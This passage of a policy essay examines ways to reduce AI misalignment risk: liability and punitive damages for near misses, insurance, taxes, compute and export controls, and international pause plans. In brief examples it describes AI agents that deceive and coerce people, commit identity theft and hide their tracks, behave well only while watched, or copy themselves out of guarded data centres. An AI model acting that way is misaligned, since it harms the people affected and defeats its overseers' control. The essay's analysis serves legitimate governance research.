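A developer that could pay damages in full would choose the comprehensive programme, but one with $5 billion would choose the basic programme, even though catastrophe is ten times as likely under it.

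Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for negligence, under which a careful developer may owe nothing. If a court would excuse a developer that had the advanced programme, the total for that programme falls from $75 million to $50 million, making it the cheapest choice. He thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but on his figures the incentive is too small. Even with no safety work, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so it won't spend $200 million to avoid that loss, whatever the court decides. Under either rule, a developer that cares only about money will spend much less on safety than society needs.

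A disaster can also make the next one more likely. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may "gamble for resurrection", in Ramakrishnan's phrase, by rushing out an even riskier product that might earn enough to save it.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm in a way that suggested it could have caused a much larger one, the developer would pay punitive damages for that risk on top of compensation for the actual harm.

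In a case Weil described to Filan, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred of them fall ill. They can sue, and the company can afford to compensate them. But the company had released a system that would deceive and coerce people to finish a task, and it couldn't have been confident that the harm would be so limited. Weil would make it pay for the risk of greater harm too.

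In an invented example, a release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100 million harm that the developer can compensate, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe that it can't. The expected cost of the smaller harm is $1 million, and that of the catastrophe is $1 billion. Ordinary damages would therefore charge the developer about a thousandth of the expected cost of its decision. To recover the rest from the smaller cases, which happen in only one release in 100, a court has to award

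$$\frac{0.0001 \times 10{,}000 \text{ billion}}{0.01} = 100 \text{ billion dollars}$$

in punitive damages each time.

A few of the richest technology companies might survive one such award, but insurance wouldn't cover it. Weil assumes in his paper that companies could insure harms of up to a trillion dollars, but he told Filan that actual policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. A developer that could pay only $10 billion would face $100 million in expected damages, a tenth of what it should face. The proposal is meant to deal with developers that can't pay, but its effect still depends on how much they can pay. Even so, $100 million is a hundred times what the developer would expect to pay without punitive damages.

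The size of the award depends on how common near misses are. If the smaller harm happened in one release in ten, an award of $10 billion each time would be enough, which is roughly what a developer could insure. If it happened in one release in a thousand, the award would have to be $1 trillion. It also depends on how likely the jury thinks a catastrophe is. A jury that put the chance at one in a million instead of one in 10,000 would award $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so experts on both sides would argue in court about how hard alignment is. Weil thinks juries needn't be precise as long as their errors don't consistently favour one side, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula, in which damages rise with the number of dangerous features from a checklist that are present in a case. Weil finds that formula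 fairly arbitrary.

The example also assumes that measures that prevent the smaller harm would prevent the catastrophe too. Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that this is true, because otherwise developers might fix the small failures and leave the dangerous fault in place. Safety tests carry the same risk when engineers learn to pass them.

American law doesn't allow such awards now. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and that no court has based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation, and in the example above the ratio is a thousand to one. Weil thinks it would be reasonable for judges to make the change but tells people not to expect it. State legislatures could remove the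 requirement of malice or recklessness, though the constitutional question would remain.

### Slow courts and hidden evidence

Even with the right rules, the courts might act too late. They can't announce in advance how they will treat a new kind of case, and if AI improves very quickly, they may not decide the first cases before a catastrophe. Weil replies that a legislature can settle the rules beforehand. Developers would then take care because they expected to be liable, and in principle the law could work without anybody paying damages.

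That reply depends on developers believing that near misses are likely, and Weil admits that his scheme wouldn't work very well if they believed the opposite. Systems near the bottom of Martin's ladder, whose faults show in what they do, should give plenty of warnings. A system that behaved well until it could get away with behaving badly might give none, and then there would be no smaller case in which to award the damages.

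Proving who caused the harm may be easier than it first appears. A victim can often trace a break-in to a particular AI system, unlike a flood, which nobody can trace to one driver's exhaust fumes. Dividing the blame may be harder when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it. Weil says that most American states let the victim collect full damages from any of the responsible companies, which can then sue one another for their shares.

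A more worrying objection is that liability punishes developers for finding out about danger. If a company investigates a near miss and writes down what it learns, it creates evidence for people who sue it, and proof that it knew of a risk can expose it to punitive damages. Like Anthropic's old promise to pause, liability gives a developer a motive to keep its estimate $\hat{T}$ low. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins by searching its own records, and under Weil's proposal such a search could be extremely expensive if a court decided the break-ins were near misses.

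Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially serious for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired investigators would be personally liable. Directors could also be liable if their company had not taken a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. This would give every developer a reason to copy the most careful one, much as a common standard does.

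Ramakrishnan doubts that these additions would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to empower independent parties to check that they do. In 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged yet, but he now writes that they are emerging.

### Insurance before release

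Developers may also give too little weight to the risk of their own bankruptcy. An executive who doesn't believe a catastrophe could happen won't fear paying damages for one, and an executive who does may accept a small chance of bankruptcy for a large chance of enormous profit. To address this, Weil proposes compulsory insurance. A regulator would decide how much cover a system needed based on how much harm it could do, and the developer could release the system only after persuading an insurer to sell it an affordable policy.

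An insurer that sees a 1% chance of a $10 billion claim has to charge at least $100 million. If better alignment halves that chance, the premium can fall by $50 million. The developer sees that saving before the release, whatever its executives believe about catastrophe. Without liability there would be no saving, because the insurer would have no claims to pay. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance alone probably won't work.

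Insurance gives a developer a reason to reduce the chance of a claim, but less reason to limit how much damage a disaster would do. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $10 trillion. Requiring developers to insure against the full $10 trillion would amount to a ban, since nobody sells that much cover.

Insurers may not want even the smaller risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* describes a move away from AI coverage, but finds some hope in the history of cyber insurance. In the 2010s insurers were nervous because they couldn't assess the risk of cyberattacks, and this led to precautions such as multi-factor authentication becoming standard. Insurers could ask for multi-factor authentication because it was already known to work. They have no comparable list of proven precautions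 for alignment, although they could insist on closed test networks and vetted training environments. A post for the Institute for Law & AI by an employee of an AI insurance start-up lists several new companies that want to price these risks. The post leaves open whether these companies will spread good practices or just help their customers escape liability through legal manoeuvres.

Wider liability can also make customers pay twice to insure the same injuries. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance. When strict liability makes companies insure those injuries again, prices rise, and the extra safety may not be worth the increase. This is a reason to reserve strict liability for large harms to strangers, who have no insurance against a catastrophe.

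### Taxes on unsafe AI

A tax penalty can apply before any accident or lawsuit. Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* proposes tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI, and escalating penalties for developers who don't comply with safety requirements. The penalties would fund public safety research. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, they could include tax surcharges and the repayment of earlier tax benefits.

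Liability gives each company a reason to look after its own systems, but no reason to do research that would mainly help its rivals. The research credits would encourage that research. Weil, probably as optimistic about liability as anyone, concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that alignment research is a public good.

The penalties are harder to design. A carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but misalignment has no such unit. A tax on large models would charge careful and careless developers the same amount, so the penalty has to depend on whether a developer complied with some safety requirement. Tax inspectors would then need an accurate test of alignment, which the writers of standards don't have. The credits also encourage "safety-washing", in which a company relabels ordinary product work as safety research to collect the money. According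 to the article's summary, the tax authority could demand detailed documentation and draw on its experience of judging research claims.

### Bills for and against

Recent American legislation has moved both toward and away from liability for harm. California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on AI injury law, it stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't create strict liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53, unlike the bill vetoed in 2024, doesn't focus on liability for harm.

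Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill Weil helped design, deals directly with misaligned agents. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, after which the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. If neither the user nor any company that modified the model could reasonably have foreseen this, the bill would make the developer liable for conduct that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. The victims wouldn't have to name a precaution the developer had failed to take.

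S.2937, a bill in Congress, would let people sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or a dangerous product, according to PolicyRisk. A bill introduced in Vermont, H.792 (2026), would also set liability standards for developers. A European Union directive due to apply from December 2026 makes it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software, but the EU withdrew a separate directive on AI liability.

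The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, and would stop them from passing the cost to their customers by contract. The bill does not require insurance or provide punitive damages for near misses, so it would have most effect on disasters that are large enough to count but small enough for a developer to pay for. Weil's clinical trial, with a few hundred people ill, would probably fall below the bill's threshold of 500.

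A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026, SB 3444, would do the opposite by shielding frontier developers from civil liability for harms of about the same size. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that a developer would qualify if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Developers would have a reason to publish the reports, but once a developer had done so, and as long as it wasn't reckless, more alignment work would save it nothing in damages for a catastrophe.

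## What can control of computing power do for alignment?

Computing power, or compute, is easier to regulate than misalignment because inspectors can count it. Misalignment has no agreed measure on which to base a tax or safety standard. Developers train the most capable AI systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a government that controls the supply of those chips can influence who builds such systems and how fast.

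*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Large training runs are hard to hide because their data centres draw enormous amounts of power. The owner of a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two developers can't use the same capacity at once. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Few companies can make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other firms' most advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres.

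Ideas are much harder to control than computing power because anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Talented researchers are hard to count or compare, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control them. A trained AI model is also hard to control because thieves can copy it and run a copy on far fewer chips than it took to train.

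A misaligned system may have access to private code and to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, before a company releases it, so rules that apply only at release may come too late. Governments can intervene before training by controlling access to chips. But the number of chips a developer uses doesn't measure how well it aligns its systems, so compute controls can reduce misalignment risk only indirectly.

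### Four routes from chips to alignment

One way to reduce misalignment risk is to limit how many companies have enough computing power to train frontier systems. Suppose each such company has an independent 10% chance of being reckless enough to release a misaligned system. The chance that at least one does so is 65% with ten companies and 27% with three, though keeping the other seven out doesn't make the remaining three more careful.

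Control of computing power can also give a careful developer a longer lead. The developer can then slow down to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But a reckless developer could use the lead to get even further ahead, so this approach depends on the controlling party being careful itself. If a government denies chips to foreign developers, its own developers gain time, but the risk falls only if they spend that time on alignment.

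A cap on training works even if developers don't care about safety. The authorities forbid any training run above a certain number of operations and withhold chips from anyone who might exceed it. But they need the judgement to set the cap low enough and the willingness to apply it to their own country's companies. A cap also allows useful research. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested most of their alignment methods on small models.

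Finally, chips can help developers verify one another's promises. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm will hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Counting chips and checking how people use them could justify that expectation. Neither firm has to trust the other's intentions, as long as both would rather delay together than race.

### When a higher price makes developers safer

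A government could also change the price of computing instead of restricting who gets it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the model of competing developers by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, shows why the effect on safety could go either way. Each developer in the model buys computing and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. The results are

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

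Here $p$ is the system's performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well extra computing power improves safety and performance. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high $\theta$ means a steep alignment tax. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one.

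Among identical developers, a higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a price rise leads a developer to halve its spending on both safety and performance. Less safety work makes the system more dangerous, but lower performance makes it easier to keep safe. Together, these effects multiply the odds of safety by $(1/2)^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, the cut raises that chance to about 85% when $\theta$ is 2 and lowers it to about 77% when $\theta$ is 0.5.

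Nobody knows which side of the line real AI is on. Jensen and colleagues mention experiments in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates, which would favor making computing cheaper. But if Cotton-Barratt is right that the alignment tax has a peak, $\theta$ isn't constant. Making computing more expensive might then do little good now but a lot as developers approach the peak.

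A government that can charge developers different prices for computing power faces a harder choice, because a modest subsidy to one developer can make the others cut corners on safety to keep up. A huge subsidy works in the model because the others can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This result depends on the prize for winning being fixed. Real companies earn more from a better AI system even when they have no rivals, so a company with an overwhelming advantage might keep pushing for performance anyway.

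If two developers both know how hard safety is but one fears a disaster more, subsidising the less fearful one can be safer than subsidising the other over much of the range that Jensen and colleagues tested. The less fearful developer feels less pressure to race once it is ahead, and the more fearful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. If the more fearful developer gets the subsidy instead, the less fearful one is behind and takes bigger risks.

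Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. Developers in the model can't leave the race, and they choose their spending only once, so nobody can gain time by pausing. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the model's creators, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. It suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably do much better. Such a discount would reward effort directly, but it would require reliable tests of alignment, which auditors still lack.

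### How better algorithms use up a lead

Even if a government keeps most chips away from a rival, the rival will need fewer of them each year. Suppose a leading developer pauses, and a rival has a fraction $f$ of the leader's computing power. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every $h$ months, the rival catches up after

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

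Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that $h$ is about eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave a faster but uncertain estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient every year. The table shows what each rate implies.

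| Rate of algorithmic progress | Rival has 10% of the computing | Rival has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Halving every 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Sixfold gain every year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

A lead of 2.2 years rather than 1.3 can decide whether a system ends up aligned. In the threshold model's first example, alignment requires a delay of at most 24 months, if it is achievable at all. Suppose the leader pauses for as long as it stays ahead, then releases its system. A 27-month lead is long enough for every case in which alignment is achievable, so the risk is 20%. A 15-month lead is too short for the 24-month case, so the risk is 40%, the same as with a six-month lead.

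In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States could pause alone for roughly six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at MIRI, which favours a worldwide halt, so the estimate supports their case that a single country can't do enough.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the result. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because researchers need chips for their experiments. At half the usual speed, a 27-month lead would last 54 months. But AI systems that automate research could speed up that progress, and a rival that can still buy or build chips won't stay at a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the rival doubled its supply every year while $h$ was eight months, it would catch up in about 16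 months instead of 27.

Better algorithms weaken training caps in the same way. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the proposed cap. Nobody would monitor runs below $10^{22}$. Once algorithms become a hundred times as efficient, a run just below that level could produce a model that now requires a run at the cap. That efficiency gain would take 4.4 years if $h$ is eight months, and 2.6 years if efficiency rises sixfold a year.

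The authorities could keep lowering the thresholds, although that would eventually bring ordinary computer users under supervision. Or they could restrict research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues also propose. Carlsmith points out that such research doesn't need anything as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that the surveillance required to be highly confident nobody was doing it secretly would be frightening. He thinks a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful about decades. Compute control is therefore more suitable if alignment takes a few years to solve than if it takes decades. Carlsmith also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

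### Do export controls calm the race or sharpen it?

The United States has mainly used its power over chips to preserve its lead. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, partly because Nvidia had designed products that fell just below the limits.

This could backfire. In the pricing model, safety can be especially bad when one developer is only slightly ahead, since those behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. People in the AI race experiment described earlier were similarly inclined when they had fallen behind. Controls also give China a reason to develop its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the supply chain will be less concentrated, and the United States will lose much of its power to enforce a cap or verify a promise. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China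 could benefit their Chinese competitors, though his company stands to earn billions from sales there.

However, an export control works more like a higher price for the rival than a subsidy to the leader. In the pricing model, if safety becomes costly enough as performance rises, raising only one developer's price makes disaster less likely within some range. The restricted developer may want to race harder but has less computing power to do so. A large gap would also give the leader time to slow down. So the objection is strongest against weak controls, which can make a rival feel threatened without holding it back much.

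Events since 2025 weaken the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Beijing then restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The earlier US controls may have helped cause this preference for domestic chips, but relaxing them did not end it.

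A US licence also didn't guarantee that a chip would reach China. The US approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. But in July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Around 600,000 H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why.

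Other chips reached Chinese developers illegally. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power in countries such as Singapore, where data centres could buy the chips without a licence.

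A new rule closes part of that gap. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau released it, but says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it (BIS, 2026). It is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using chips remotely. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre already has if it starts using them this way (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Exports to five more countries, including Singapore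 and Malaysia, now generally need a licence too.

If each of those 750 chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a customer just under the limit could train a model at MIRI's proposed cap of $10^{24}$ operations in about 39 days, but would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$. Renting from several data centres for a single large run wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts sites that share a workload as linked.

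The conditions for selling H200s covered matters such as the supply left for American customers, checks on Chinese buyers and a 25% tariff, but none required an American developer to use its lead to work on alignment. That is a large omission if the controls are judged as alignment policy. The controls may give OpenAI or Anthropic more time to pause, if either chooses to. If American developers use the lead to race one another, Chinese developers could end up further behind without anyone's systems becoming better aligned.

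### What inspectors can learn from chips

Smuggling would be harder if chips could report where they were. A server in a known place could send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia has built software that could indicate which country its chips are in, but its use is optional for customers, and Nvidia has opposed a law that would make location checks compulsory.

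That law, the Chip Security Act, is now close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China. Congress still has to pass the package. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

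How much the law helps will depend on the method the government picks. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, periodic inspections could be enough to meet the requirement, without any electronic check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since a data centre operator who expects a visit can move the chips first. The bill would give the government up to a year to impose the requirement.

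A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is being used for, which matters more for a cap on training. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring that would first establish whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to monitor this without exposing private data. They also discuss physically limiting the connections between chips, so that people couldn't combine thousands of them for one large run. They caution that some techniques still need fundamental research, and that badly designed controls could leak commercial secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs them. Their exemption for small-scale computing would protect ordinary users, but the controls would then miss a small, specialised model with dangerous abilities.

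An agreement to slow down can be worth making even if inspectors miss some chips. The catch-up formula applies to secret projects as well as open rivals. If $h$ is eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power used for the paused frontier systems would match them in 2.2 years, and one with a hundredth would take 4.4 years. Each tenfold reduction in the computing power that cheats can hide would add 2.2 years to the pause, or 1.3 years if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

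## Can agreements to slow down buy the time alignment needs?

A developer that pauses alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. If it is six months ahead and alignment takes 24 months, after six months it has to release an unaligned system or let a rival overtake it. Carlsmith calls accepting being overtaken "dropping out of the race", and suggests that a developer might do it because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will. It could still publish safety research, and would have more resources for it, but the companies that stayed in the race would keep building dangerous systems.

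If several developers slow down together, the pause can last longer than any one developer's lead. How long depends on who stays outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone. They expect a pause by the United States and China to last a couple of years before someone else caught up, or longer if the two countries enforced it worldwide. In the threshold model's first example, a six-month pause leaves a 40% risk of failure and a 24-month pause leaves 20%. A rival's agreement to wait could therefore halve the risk without itself adding to knowledge about alignment.

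A national government can make every company in its country slow down at once. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this. He thinks companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power and commercial flight, and that going ahead should be illegal until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. No government has that authority over both the United States and China, so each would need its own reasons to keep a promise to slow down.

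### Would either side keep the promise?

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma people often compare it to, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. If yours builds it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If the other country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise that country leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is only 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

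Count extinction as 0 and an order led by your country as 1, and let $s$ be the value you put on the shared order. If the other country is going slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and going slowly is worth $0.9s$. You should go slowly if

$$s > \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56$$

If one country is rushing, the other should rush too, because it would be safer and better off if it got there first. Each country therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do, as firms do in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to wander off will chase a hare instead.

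To see how much trust this takes, suppose you value an order led by the other country at 0.2 and the shared order at 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to get there first. The table shows what you can expect.

| | They go slowly | They rush |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slowly** | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| **You rush** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

A country that slows down gains 0.04 if the other does too and loses 0.21 if it doesn't, so it should slow down only if it is at least 84% sure that the other will. If it valued the other country's order at 0.5 and the shared order at 0.75, 46% would be enough. Such an agreement needs assurance more than punishment, because neither country wants to cheat a partner that is really slowing down. Each needs to know that the other is slowing down, and chip inspections could help with that. Some punishment would still be useful when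 the gain from cooperating is as small as 0.04, since a minor change in either country's situation could erase it.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If American leaders say that China will obviously cheat, China has less reason to slow down, and its failure to do so will seem to prove them right.

All this assumes that both countries understand the risk. In the table, a leader who thinks the chance of extinction from building first is 45% instead of 50% will rush even if the other country has stopped, because rushing then looks worth 0.55. A leader who puts the risk at 5% whether or not anyone rushes sees no safety benefit in a deal, and will prefer an open race to sharing power if their country has a better than even chance of winning. Proof that the other side has slowed down won't help, since it only makes the race look easier to win. Carlsmith, who credits Karnofsky with emphasising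 this point, notes that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would like a deal. In such a case, better evidence about the danger might help more than better inspections.

### Two plans for using the time

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out a different approach, Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its creators present it as a detailed story about what they think should happen, not as a forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story while other countries follow their own interests.

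| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Leaders come to see the risk of extinction; smaller steps can begin earlier | Alarming events in the late 2020s persuade the United States to offer China a deal |
| **Limits on training** | A ban on the largest runs, with approval and monitoring for medium-sized ones | A temporary halt, then a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
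| **Limits on research** | A ban on research towards more capable general AI | Companies reveal their research, and governments can agree to forbid a practice |
| **Enforcement** | Inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project | Inspections, joint control of chips, and a threat to each side's data centres |
| **Use of the time** | Alignment research until there is an established consensus that its methods work | About ten years of alignment research by AI systems as able as the best human experts |

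Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. To check compliance with the research ban, inspectors would interview researchers and governments would protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

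The AI Futures Project estimates that the American and Chinese governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines to keep the other from capturing them, so neither could use them to restart the race.

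The plans differ most over how long a deal would last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If so, the two countries have about a decade to get what they want from the deal. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could fail too, and that leaders might have to choose between ending it and letting a secret project finish first. But they want to stop well before AI becomes dangerous. Once a system can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which takes far more intrusive measures.

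People also disagree about whether more capable AI would help with alignment. In Plan A, development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI systems reach the level of top human geniuses. These systems might not be aligned, so their developers would keep them in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did. Connections to the outside would be so slow that a system would need decades to copy itself out. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated alignment research "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that the first systems able to do the work might not solve the problem quickly, and that building more capable ones to help would bring back the danger. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support Plan A for faults that have a good test. Plan A most needs automated researchers for problems that nobody knows how to test for, and the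 experiments don't show whether they could solve those.

*AI 2040* also discusses a complete halt, called Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a halt would be preferable if the deal were likely to be stable and more capable systems were unlikely to help much with safety. It also says that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within about ten years.

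In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's creators puts the chance of a great future at 95% with ten years of a well-executed Plan A, 50% with a crude ten-year cap on computing that makes no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 95% assumes that governments carry out the plan well, which is the hardest part. Suppose that a badly executed Plan A is no better than no slowdown. On these figures, governments should choose it over the crude cap only if they have at least a 40% chance of carrying it out well:

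$$0.95k + 0.20(1-k) > 0.50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k > 0.4$$

A failed Plan A might be worse than no slowdown, because the plan involves building many new data centres to run the alignment research. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed them, the race would restart with much more computing power. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's creators, thinks building them makes sense only if rapid growth has large benefits and both the monitoring and the threat to destroy them are reliable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years without the risk from so many new machines.

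Both plans also need strong enforcement at the beginning, when it is hardest to provide. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that AI systems could eventually help enforce the deal but would be rather weak at it when the deal had to start.

### Why approval is harder than a halt

To check that a country has stopped, inspectors mostly need to know where its chips are and whether anyone is using them to train a new system. Before approving the country's next system, they have to judge whether it is safe, which may require knowing exactly how the developer built it.

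Inside one country, this is manageable with the kind of regulator Carlsmith describes, which reads each company's safety case, keeps its secrets and has no AI project of its own. But if the United States submitted a safety case to an international body, some of the staff might be Chinese or secretly working for China, and American officials would assume that every algorithm in it would leak. A leak could also shorten the pause, because better algorithms would help any secret Chinese project running on hidden chips catch up sooner. China would have the same worry about American staff.

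One solution is to approve nothing until the danger has passed, but then nobody can build the more capable systems that might help with alignment. Carlsmith also thinks countries are less likely to accept a halt with no way out. Plan A proposes another solution, which is to give up on secrecy. Under what it calls total research transparency, every frontier company would have to reveal its algorithms and let outsiders experiment with its models, though it could keep the weights private.

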